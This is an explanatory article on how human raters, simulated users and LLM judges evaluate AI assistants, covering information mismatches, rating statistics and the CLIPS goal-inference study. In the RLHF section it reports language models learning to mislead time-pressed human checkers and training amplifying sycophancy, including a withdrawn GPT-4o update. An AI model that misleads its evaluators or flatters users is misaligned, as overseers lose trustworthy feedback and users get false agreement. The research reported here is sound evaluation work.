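# Human raters and simulated users in the evaluation of AI assistants: who sees what, and what the ratings then mean

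## Who judges an AI assistant, and what does each party see?

An AI assistant is a computer system that takes requests in ordinary language and acts on them. It may answer a question, correct a text, or use tools such as a calendar, a mailbox or a company's booking database. Much of this work has no answer key, so developers need judges to assess whether the help was good. Some studies pay strangers to read a conversation and score it. Others ask the user for a verdict or have another AI model do the scoring. The verdict depends on both the assistant's behaviour and what the judge knew of the situation.

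Evaluating an AI assistant involves three parties. The assistant is the system being evaluated. The principal is the person whose goals it should serve, in most products the user. The rater is a person who judges the assistant's behaviour, or who solves the same problem so that researchers can compare the answers. Each party has an information set, meaning everything available to it when it acted or judged. These sets, written X_S for the assistant, X_P for the principal and X_R for the rater, are rarely the same.

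### An invented example

Suppose a user called Dana types "move my meeting with Sam". (Dana, Sam and the scores below are invented.) The assistant finds one meeting with Sam in her calendar, on Thursday at 15:00, and sees that she is free on Friday at 11:00. It also finds an unread email from Sam asking to meet at that time instead. It moves the meeting and replies that she is now seeing Sam on Friday at 11:00. But Sam's plans changed again after he wrote, and he and Dana had just agreed by phone to meet on Monday, which she forgot to mention. The rater sees only the request and the reply.

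| Item | Dana (X_P) | Assistant (X_S) | Rater (X_R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | yes | yes | yes |
| The reply | yes | yes (wrote it) | yes |
| The calendar | yes | yes | no |
| Sam's unread mail | no | yes | no |
| The phone call | yes | no | no |

With only two items to go on, the rater sees an assistant that picked a day and an hour nobody had mentioned. Two points out of five seems fair, with a note that it should have asked. If the rater also sees Sam's mail, the same reply looks attentive and the score rises to five. If the rater sees the phone call instead of the mail, the meeting is in the wrong place, and the score for that same reply might drop to one.

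Adding only the calendar would change little, since it shows that the Friday hour was free but gives no reason for choosing it. So a missing item matters when it would help the rater tell a good action from a bad one, and many would not. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend testing this by giving or withholding particular pieces of context and observing how the judgments of people and AI systems change.

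Dana's view is incomplete too, because she hasn't read the mail and cannot see why the assistant chose Friday. The person who was helped has different information from other judges, but still lacks some of what is needed to judge the assistant.

### Three jobs for human participants

Papers often call all their participants "raters", although the participants may be doing quite different work.

One job is grading finished conversations. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) had two people label 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant serves the customers of an airline or a shop and edits a database under a written policy. The labellers saw the policy, the customer's context, the full transcript, the calls that changed data with their results, and a record of which changes took effect. They did not see the name of the model, the benchmark's answer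 key or any automatic evaluator's verdict. For a grader, matching means bringing X_R close to X_S, so that the verdict concerns what the assistant could reasonably have done. This doesn't require showing the grader everything, and if the labellers had seen the other verdicts, their labels could not have served as an independent check.

Some human participants solve the same problem as the AI instead of grading it. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), 100 people each worked through 15 puzzles in which a player moves about a grid and then gives a robot an instruction. They had to say which coloured gem the player was after and how the robot should help. The researchers compared the robot's choices with the participants' choices, which requires both sides to have the same evidence. Their assistant could keep revising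 its guess about the player's goal while it helped, so they froze the guess after the instruction, where the participants' evidence stopped. Differences in tools also affect such comparisons. If a person has a search engine and the model doesn't, the test partly measures the search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe the resources that human participants had and any differences between their test and the AI system's.

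A participant can also play the principal, receiving a goal and talking to the assistant to achieve it. Giving this participant the same information as the assistant would ruin the study, because part of an assistant's work is finding out what the principal wants. The participant should have X_P, so somebody playing Dana needs to know about the phone call and should not have read Sam's mail. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, rate studies with real users as the most faithful record of interaction under controlled conditions, but point out that they are hard to reproduce, since even the same person behaves differently the second time. This is one reason to use simulated users, which are programs that play the principal.

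### Turning judgments into numbers

The simplest way to collect judgments is a rating scale. Im's labels were yes or no. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), users scored conversations from 1 to 10. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people a slider from 0 to 100, plus a second slider for confidence, and took their questions from nine AI benchmarks that list one correct answer per question. One item asked how supportive the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was. The benchmark's answer is "unsupportive", but the participants' mean rating was 69.4, on the supportive side, with a standard deviation of 21.6. A yes-or-no question would not have captured that spread. People also use scales differently, so one person's 7 can mean the same as another's 5, and *SimulatorArena* therefore rescaled the human scores before using them.

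Pairwise preference sidesteps that nuisance by asking only which of two replies is better. To get scores back out of such choices, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out as follows. Each reply y to a prompt has a hidden score r(y), and the chance that a rater prefers y to y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

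Equal scores give a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. A preference doesn't show whether either reply was acceptable, because one can be preferred even when both are bad.

When people and a machine have answered the same items, researchers often report the correlation between the machine's answers and the mean human answer. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how nearly the two sets of numbers lie on a straight line. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* reports that in the gem puzzles, the assistant's guesses about the player's goal correlated with the participants' mean at 0.93, while the median participant's ratings correlated with that mean at 0.85. The assistant can match the mean more closely than a typical participant does because averaging removes individual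 slips. Averaging also hides real disagreement. On some of the irony items in the study by Ying and colleagues, participants gathered at both ends of the slider and were confident there, so a mean in the middle would describe hardly any of them. A constant error doesn't change r either, so a judge whose scores are all exactly two points too high still gets a perfect 1.

The last measure concerns agreement between raters. Two people who both say "pass" most of the time will agree often even if neither is paying attention. McHugh traces the correction for this to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who expected some agreement among raters who don't know the right answer. Cohen's kappa is

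κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Take two raters and 100 replies. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80, so p_o = 0.80. Each passes 80% overall, so by chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the replies and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes p_e = 0.68. Then κ = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Had each rater passed only half of the replies, the same 80% agreement would have given κ = 0.60.

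Im's two labellers show the effect in real data. They agreed in 84.2% of conversations on whether the assistant had handled the task correctly (κ = 0.686), and in 74.2% on whether it had complied with the policy, where κ was only 0.306. They had raised their agreement on the policy question from 65.0% by meeting to settle their criteria, but both then said "compliant" more often, so chance agreement rose as well. Solving the κ formula for chance agreement, p_e, gives about 0.50 for the task and 0.63 for the policy.

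A low kappa can mean that the raters lacked information they needed. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers tried to tell from text alone whether an AI system had really followed its instructions. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for larger groups, was 0.130, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. This was a small preprint study with a task designed to be hard, so the number itself should carry little weight. A high kappa doesn't guarantee that the raters are right, because raters who lack the same information can make the same mistake. If twenty careful people saw only Dana's request and the reply, most might well write "should have asked".

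### Ratings as training, and models as raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters score highly. Developers collect ratings of the model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to raise the predicted ratings of its outputs.

An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt to rate an assistant in place of a person. It sees only what the prompt contains. One comparison prompt printed in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) supplies a task description, the user's question and two answers. In Dana's case, a judge given this kind of prompt would have as little information as the human rater.

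Giving a judge more information does not always make its verdicts more accurate. In 11 of Im's labelled conversations, the assistant made a database change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. An LLM judge that read the transcript and the tool calls passed all 11, and it passed them all again when it was also given the policy document. A stronger model passed 6 without the policy and none with it, but with the policy it also failed most of the correct conversations. Eleven cases are few, but they show that adding a missing item to X_R helps only a rater who can use it.

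Mistakes in ratings matter more when the ratings are used for RLHF, because the model learns from them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: what developers want (such as a correct answer), the rating a hurried person gives, and the reward used in training, which imitates that rating, including its mistakes. They gave people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the passages, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 on the programs, while correctness hardly improved. With one of the rewards, the share of wrong answers about the passages that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models were small by today's standards, with about seven billion parameters.

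Shapira and colleagues give the mechanism in a form that doesn't depend on size. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply y by a factor proportional to e^(βr(y)), where r is the learned reward and β the strength of the training pressure. Let g be 1 if a reply shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The frequency of that behaviour then changes by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

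where the covariance is taken over the untrained model's replies and Z is the average of e^(βr) over them. Whatever tends to go with high reward becomes more common, for good reasons or bad. Their own subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the algebra applies to any g. Let g stand for "asks the user before acting". If raters who cannot see the mailbox keep rewarding the question, training will produce an assistant that asks Dana which day she had in mind while Sam's answer sits in her inbox. Random slips tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. A gap in what the raters see does not, since it pushes all of them the same way.

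Users' judgments can also mislead training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small number of users who tried the model before launch had liked it.

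### Knowing less and knowing more

A rater can know less than the assistant or more. A rater who knows less must guess at the reasons for an action, so the score reflects both the assistant's quality and the quality of the guess. The people who design the evaluation choose how much the rater sees. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested which of eight subsets of an AI system's output helped people check facts.

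Some raters have information the assistant could not have had, often the outcome. *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* (2026) had people score reports meant to help a shopper choose, and told them to treat the product the shopper actually bought as the "absolute anchor for accuracy". This is a sensible way to test whether a report pointed to the right product, but a harsher way to judge its reasoning. If a shopper with a long history of buying running shoes buys sandals one day, a report that sensibly favoured running shoes loses marks for bad luck.

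A rater can know more than the assistant about one thing and less about another. Someone who hears about Sam's phone call but never sees his mail knows more than the assistant about where the meeting belongs and less about why it moved to Friday. That rater will probably call the assistant careless.

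## How does an evaluation with matched information work from start to finish?

The puzzles about coloured gems come from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, in which Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying, Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum tested an assistant they named CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). They gave the same puzzles to CLIPS, 100 people and several rival programs, and tried to give them all the same evidence. Some inputs still differed, and a few of those differences affect what the scores mean.

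### The game

A human player and a robot move through a small maze, seen from above. The maze holds four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and the player wants exactly one. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys, pass them to the player when the two stand side by side, and unlock doors, but it can't pick up a gem. Both can see the whole map. The player is the principal, and CLIPS, which controls the robot, isn't told which gem the player wants.

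In a typical puzzle, the player takes a few steps and then gives a single instruction, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" One maze has three red keys, and which one is useful depends on the gem. In another, the player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, so a robot that does exactly as told provides only one of the two. The researchers limited the player to one instruction because a second would have revealed the goal.

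### From moves and words to a likely goal

CLIPS infers which gem the player wants from the player's moves and words. It starts by giving each gem a one-in-four chance. For each gem, it then computes a joint plan, meaning how a sensible pair would divide the work of reaching it, and estimates how likely those moves and words would be under that plan.

For the moves, CLIPS makes the chance of each option proportional to e^(−βQ), where Q is the estimated cost of reaching the gem by way of that option and β measures how reliably people choose cheap options. A detour is therefore possible but improbable. For the words, it lists the steps of the plan that a speaker might mention (fetching, unlocking, handing over) and builds candidate commands from up to three of them. A language model then estimates how likely somebody with that command in mind would be to say what the player said. In simplified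 form, the combination is

P(gem | moves, words) ∝ P(gem) × P(moves | gem) × P(words | gem),

where ∝ means that CLIPS rescales the results for the four gems so that they sum to 1. Suppose that only the yellow and the blue gem are still in the running. (These numbers are invented.) The moves have probability 0.3 if the player wants yellow and 0.1 if blue, while the words have probability 0.2 and 0.4. The starting chances are equal and drop out, the products are 0.06 and 0.04, and yellow ends up at 60%.

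The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the gems that are still plausible goals. In one puzzle, the player asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 is the efficient route to the likeliest gem, but opening it puts another plausible gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both. Suppose the two gems have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Door 2 has a cost of 10 if the player wants the likelier gem and 50 if not, while Door 3 has a cost of 12 either way. The expected cost of Door 2 is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22, which is higher than 12, so the robot opens Door 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a variant that drew one gem at random according to its probability and pursued only that gem. This variant opened Door 2 66% of the time.

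### What an idle robot may conclude

The robot stands still while the player makes the opening moves. A third-person observer watching a team with a shared plan can learn from both members: if one of them does nothing, the plan probably doesn't need that member to act. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled such an observer in 2023, in a forerunner of CLIPS. The robot can't draw the same conclusion about itself, since it is standing still only because it doesn't know the player's goal yet.

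Invented numbers show how badly this can go wrong. Take two equally likely goals, A and B. The player needs help to reach A, so a robot that was following the joint plan would be idle with probability only 0.1. The player can reach B alone, and there the probability is 0.9. An outside observer who sees an idle robot computes

P(B) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the robot applies this formula to itself, it becomes 90% certain that the player doesn't need it, based only on the fact that it hasn't helped so far. A second idle turn with the same probabilities raises the figure to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%, and each further idle turn gives the robot more reason to keep waiting.

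The remedy is to leave the robot's own actions out of the calculation. The odds then stay even until the player does something. If the player makes a move twice as likely under A as under B, the chance of A rises to two thirds. Had the robot counted one idle turn as evidence, the same move would have left A at 0.2 / 1.1, about 18%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the correction with computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do*-operator, which marks a value that an agent sets by intervening rather than one it observes. They point out that earlier work had used the observer's formula for participants as well.

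The distinction also applies outside mazes. An assistant that has left Sam's email unanswered for a day shouldn't treat its own silence as evidence that Dana wants no reply. The distinction also makes it harder to match information, because a rater watches from outside and must answer on the robot's behalf. Two raters with identical information could still disagree about whether the robot's stillness is evidence of anything.

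### What each party received

CLIPS, the participants and GPT-4V (a 2023 OpenAI model that accepted pictures as well as text) all received the same 30 puzzles and the same sentences from the player. They received the rest of the information in different forms.

| Item | CLIPS | Participants | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maze | a symbolic description of objects and positions | an animation | the last frame of the animation |
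| The player's moves | the exact sequence | seen in the animation | whatever the last frame showed |
| The rules | code, with a cost for each action | a tutorial and five comprehension questions | text in the prompt |
| Possible goals | a list of four gems with equal odds | four tick boxes | four colours named in the prompt |
| Form of the answer | a probability for each gem | any number of ticks | the likeliest gem |

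The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for paid studies. Each person worked through 15 puzzles, for a total of 1,500 answers, or 50 per puzzle. After ticking every gem that seemed likely, the participant chose from a menu of keys to fetch or doors to unlock. With the menu, people didn't have to plan the entire route. But they could also see what could count as help, so the test doesn't show whether they would have thought of those options unprompted.

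Participants earned a bonus for good answers. Someone who ticked N gems got 1/N of a point if the true gem was among them, and a further point for choosing exactly the right help. The researchers wanted answers that were accurate and honest about doubt, but this rule doesn't quite reward honesty about doubt. If a participant thinks one gem is 60% likely and another 40%, ticking only the first earns 0.6 points on average and ticking both earns 0.5, so a participant trying to maximize the bonus would hide the doubt. The bonus was small, since a perfect run of 15 puzzles earned 30 points, worth one dollar.

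The participants' evidence ended with the instruction, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues froze CLIPS's probabilities at that point and had it finish each puzzle using them. Otherwise, CLIPS might have fetched the right key only after seeing the player turn a corner, which the participants never saw. It would then have appeared to have better judgment than the participants when it only had more information.

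### The scores

The accuracy of a goal guess is the probability it assigns to the true gem. For the choice of help, precision is the share of chosen keys or doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that were chosen. A robot that fetches one of the two keys needed has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

Two of the rival programs are versions of CLIPS that use half of its evidence, one only the words and the other only the moves. Two others, the "literal" assistants, carry out a likely reading of the command without considering the goal. When several keys fit the command, one picks the most efficient key and the other picks any of them.

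| | Probability on true gem | Precision of help | Recall of help | Correlation with mean human goal rating | Correlation with mean human choice of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | – | 0.47 |
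| Literal, any match | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Perfect scores in the first column were impossible because some puzzles leave several gems equally plausible. CLIPS's lead over the participants in guessing the gem is too small to support a firm conclusion, given standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04. Its lead in choosing help is clearer. GPT-4V did barely better than random guessing, which would average 0.25.

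Freezing made little difference to CLIPS. When the researchers let it keep learning, its precision and recall both rose from 0.97 to 1.00. The moves-only program improved far more, from 0.43 to 0.88 in precision and from 0.40 to 0.90 in recall, and its correlation with the participants' choices rose from 0.45 to 0.83. The frozen figures are therefore suited to testing whether a program reads a given set of clues as people do. They don't measure how useful a robot would be in operation, and the 0.43 understates the practical value of watching a person's moves because the researchers froze the program for the matched comparison.

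### The average participant is not a participant

The median participant's correlation with the mean was 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help, compared with 0.93 and 0.96 for CLIPS. Part of this lead comes from averaging, which removes individual slips from the mean but not from any one person's answers.

We can treat each person's answers as a shared judgment plus personal departures from it, such as slips, guesses and habits with tick boxes. Averaging the answers of 50 people reduces the variance of those departures to a fiftieth, so a program that reproduced the shared judgment exactly would correlate almost perfectly with the mean. Squaring the median correlation of 0.85 gives 0.72, which suggests that about 28% of the variation in a typical participant's goal answers came from these departures.

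A fairer benchmark comes from splitting the 50 people at random into two groups of 25 and correlating the groups' means. If individual deviations are independent and equally large, the median individual correlation of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.98 between the groups. Compared with that figure, CLIPS's 0.93 approximates human judgment closely but leaves some of it unexplained. A quarter of the participants also followed the mean more closely than CLIPS did for goals, with correlations of 0.94 or more.

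The answer format also helps CLIPS. It can assign a gem a probability of 60%, but a participant can only tick the gem or leave it blank, so a human figure of 60% can come only from averaging many responses.

Close agreement with people isn't always desirable, either. In their work on benchmarks, Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance (equal accuracy) from human-like performance (a similar pattern of answers, doubts and errors). They note that copying human errors may do harm on a task with right answers. The participants' precision in choosing help was 0.83, so a program that matched them perfectly would have to make their mistakes. CLIPS reached 0.97, and it may have fallen short of perfect agreement partly because it got puzzles right that many people got wrong.

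### Inputs that still differed

GPT-4V was at the greatest disadvantage. It received a still picture where people saw movement, and it had to name the likeliest gem where people could select several. The replies that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues print show that it misread the picture. It referred to labels that weren't there and missed which gems were behind which doors, though its reasoning about what keys are for was mostly sound. Its correlation of 0.10 therefore reflects both its errors in reading the picture and whatever ability it had to infer goals, and the study cannot separate the two.

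CLIPS, by contrast, received an exact symbolic state from its designers, so it had no picture to misread. They also supplied a closed list of goals, the actions a speaker would find worth mentioning, and four possible sets of action costs. In every set, picking up a key costs the human five units and the robot one. The participants had to form their own idea of such things from the tutorial. The results therefore support a claim about CLIPS together with this handwritten description, and don't show how well it would perform if it had to build the description from a camera image.

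The researchers helped the literal assistants by simplifying sentences such as "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?", dropping the player's half. But the rules also put these assistants at a disadvantage, because once one had carried out its command, only the player could move, while CLIPS went on helping. The literal assistants' plans took about one and a half times as many steps as those of CLIPS, partly because of this rule.

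The other half of the study used 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores. In one of them, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that three of each are needed. On the VirtualHome problems, CLIPS assigned a probability of 0.63 to the true goal, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00. GPT-4V didn't attempt these problems. No participants rated them either, so the evidence that CLIPS's judgments match people's comes only from the mazes.

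### A simulated player with the assistant's own assumptions

The participants only chose from a menu, so their answers cannot be used to measure how much time a robot's help would save. To measure that, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a human who keeps acting after the instruction. The simulated human is given the true goal and follows a prepared plan to it for as long as possible. If something blocks the plan, it switches to a near-optimal joint plan for itself and the robot. It also keeps checking whether the robot is doing its share, and proceeds alone once the robot's behaviour looks ten times more like random wandering than like the joint plan.

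With this partner, the competing systems in the two settings took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS to reach the goal, and their plans cost the player 1.18 to 1.58 times as much.

The evaluation is partly circular because the simulated human is built to behave as CLIPS assumes people do. It has a plan for both parties, moves fairly efficiently and expects the robot to play its part. Good results therefore show that the assistant works when its assumptions hold, but they are weak evidence of how often those assumptions hold for real people. The circularity is less of a problem for the goal guesses and their agreement with the participants, since these depend only on what happened before the simulated human took over. But the researchers created those openings themselves, based on how people had communicated in exploratory studies.

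The failures suggest what happens when the assumptions don't fit. In the one maze where CLIPS guessed the wrong gem, the player's moves had been an inefficient way to reach the right one, and the robot confidently did the wrong thing. In one household problem, with learning switched on, the assistant and simulated human fell into a livelock, in which both keep reacting to each other and neither makes progress. The moves-only program's recovery from 0.43 to 0.88 also depended on the simulated human, whose later steps were clear evidence of its goal. A person who hesitated or changed their mind halfway would have given the program less evidence.

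### Newer models on similar puzzles

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) later gave 30 two-player mazes to newer models and to 20 new participants, who rated each gem from 0 to 100. This time the models received the full visual input. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correlated with the participants' mean at 0.81, GPT-4o at 0.36 and Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.11. The mazes, raters and answer scale all differ from those of the CLIPS study, so o3's 0.81 can't be compared directly with GPT-4V's 0.10. But o3's result does show that the 2023 failure can't be treated as a lasting limit of such models.

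The same experiment also tested LIRAS, a system built for the study, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash does part of what the CLIPS designers did by hand. Gemini writes the symbolic description from the pictures and the rules, and LIRAS then infers the goal in much the same way as CLIPS. LIRAS reached 0.78, compared with 0.11 for Gemini alone and 0.53 when Gemini had the symbolic description but had to estimate the probabilities itself. So on these mazes, a weak model benefited from both a better description and a separate procedure for weighing the evidence.

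Averaging also means that o3's correlation of 0.81 with the human mean can't be compared directly with the 0.73 correlation between two halves of the human group. Each half contained only about ten people, while o3 was compared with the mean of the whole group, which is more stable. If 0.73 is the uncorrected correlation between halves, the standard Spearman–Brown correction (2 × 0.73 / 1.73) puts the reliability of the full mean at about 0.84. A program that captured the shared judgment exactly would then correlate with that mean at the square root of 0.84, or about 0.92. The experimenters also averaged three answers from each model, because single answers varied more and did worse. This gave the models some of the benefit that the human mean already had.

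Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) show in *Theory of Mind in Action* how much a result can depend on matching. They adapted 16 of the CLIPS mazes into 20 puzzles and had 52 students solve ten each. In one condition, the models received nearly the same material as the students, including two worked problems. The students saw those problems as animations, while the models got text grids with explanations.

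| | Correct goal, nearly the same material | Correct goal, seven worked examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 80% | – |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% |

The models in the right-hand column had help that the students didn't get, including an explicit rule to infer the desired gem even when the instruction is unclear. Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can perform comparably to people, which is true when the models have this help. When given nearly the same material as the students, both models scored lower, although with 20 puzzles per model, DeepSeek-R1's shortfall could be chance (p = 0.053). The score with help is relevant to a company deciding what to put in a prompt, but not to a claim about how well models and people read the same evidence.

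Besides guessing a goal, the robot also has to act. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), more recent models had to act in grids with keys, doors and switches. They tried to pick something up 220 times and obtained 27 keys. In many episodes, a model stood on the switch that would have opened the gate but didn't connect the two. That test involved no human goal to infer, so it doesn't contradict o3's 0.81, but a model could do well at either inferring goals or acting and badly at the other.

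Researchers still differ in how closely they match inputs. *HINT-Plan* (2026) tests a robot planner that infers what a person is trying to do. The planner runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of its baselines is the same model working alone from the same observations and task instruction, which isolates the planner's contribution. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave 50 people and the models the same instructions, but the people played a graphical game and the models played a text version. The models could choose which evidence to collect before answering. With extended reasoning, they equalled or beat people at drawing conclusions from that evidence, but not at deciding what to collect.

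The frozen design doesn't test that second ability, because every party gets a fixed set of clues and nobody may ask for more. CLIPS also had no way to ask clarifying questions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding in later versions, since a person who doesn't know which red key the player means would usually just ask.

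## What do raters do when they lack the user's context?

A rater who doesn't know the user has to guess who the user is. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example of the question "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and mental alertness suits most people who might ask, but it could be unacceptable to someone with certain health conditions. A rater who sees only the question and the reply can't tell which of these people asked, so the easy option is to picture an ordinary person and score the reply for them.

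Guidelines often tell raters to imagine being the user. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* describe about 16,000 outside raters who "represent real users and their likely information needs". *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) advises raters to imagine being the user and lean towards a 5 if the reply would leave them generally happy, or a 1 if it wouldn't. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) also told its outside annotators to judge as if they were the users. A rater can follow such instructions carefully and still imagine a healthy user when the real one is ill.

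### An average over imagined users

We can treat the score of such a rater as an average. Let v(y, u) be what reply y is worth to a user of kind u, and let q(u) be the share of askers that the rater believes to be of that kind. The blind score is then

R(y) = Σ q(u) × v(y, u),

summed over every kind of user the rater thinks of.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the people who ask about coffee would rate the antioxidant reply 6 on a seven-point scale, and the other 10%, who have high blood pressure, would rate it 2. A rater who guesses these shares correctly and averages over them gives the reply 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, which no actual user would give. That looks like the score of a good reply with a small flaw, and you can't tell from it that one group would rate the reply 2. Adding raters who assume the same shares doesn't help, since they would also give 5.6.

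An average is a defensible rule if the assistant must give everyone the same reply. But the weights are the rater's guess. A rater who puts the share with high blood pressure at 2% gives 5.92, and one who pictures only a typical coffee drinker gives 6. (Few raters do sums, and many probably do picture one person and stop there.)

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) prompts an LLM judge to compare two replies as several personas, including a technical specialist and a safety advocate. It weights the personas explicitly, counting one called "Everyday User" four times.

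Pairwise choices hide a minority's needs more easily than scores do. Suppose a second reply adds a warning about blood pressure and is worth 5.7 points to every user. Its average score is higher than the first reply's, 5.7 to 5.6. But 90% of users prefer the first reply by just 0.3 points, and their choices don't record that the other 10% would gain 3.7 points from the second.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but doesn't reach the model trained on them. They prove that a reward model fitted to pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks replies by Borda count, a voting score equal to the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. This ranking matches the one by average value if hidden context makes the value of every reply vary independently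 and in the same way. In the coffee case, the rankings differ because blood pressure greatly affects the value of only one of the two replies. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from pairwise choices alone, even with unlimited data.

Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grants to afford college.

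In that example the customers vote for themselves, so the minority's votes are at least in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for such traces with a reward model that estimates a range of values for each reply instead of one number. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other, and didn't tell the model which part a judgment came from. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated value when the model learned from the helpfulness part alone and 77% when it learned from the harmlessness part alone. Training on both parts lowered the figure to 53%, which revealed that some information was missing.

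If outside raters all picture the typical coffee drinker, they all pick the first reply. It then wins 100% of the choices instead of 90%, and the data contain no sign that anyone would have chosen differently.

### Judging with none, some or all of the conversation

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) varied how much of a conversation raters could read. Crowd workers judged the same replies from 40 dialogues in ReDial, a collection in which one person looks for a film and another recommends one, so the "system" replies they rated were written by people. Some workers saw only the current exchange, others also saw the three messages before it, and others saw the previous seven, which the researchers treated as the full context.

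Three workers judged the relevance of each reply by answering yes or no to whether the film fitted the user's request. Three rated its usefulness on a three-level scale. Workers rating usefulness also saw the user's next message, which was not yet available to the recommender when replying.

Without the earlier messages, workers rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that the workers lacked evidence for marking a reply down. This fits the averaging account. If a film would suit seven in ten of the requests a worker can imagine, "relevant" is always the best guess, so the worker also rates the film relevant in the three in ten cases where it doesn't suit the request.

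Missing context can also lower scores. In the invented case of Dana's meeting, the rater who hadn't seen Sam's email marked the assistant down because the reason for the assistant's choice was in that email. The film raters more often lacked a reason to object, such as the user having already seen the film.

The researchers then tried three short substitutes for the conversation, each shown next to the current exchange. The simplest was the user's own first request, which they found by searching for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". GPT-4 wrote the other two, which were a one-sentence statement of what the user wanted and a summary of the dialogue. Agreement between workers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was as follows.

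| Shown with the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of the need | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation, but they agreed less about usefulness once they had the full context, because the user's next message sometimes contradicted the earlier ones. For instance, a recommender might suggest a film the user had already seen, and the user would reply that they planned to watch it. Some workers based their ratings on the earlier messages and others on the reply.

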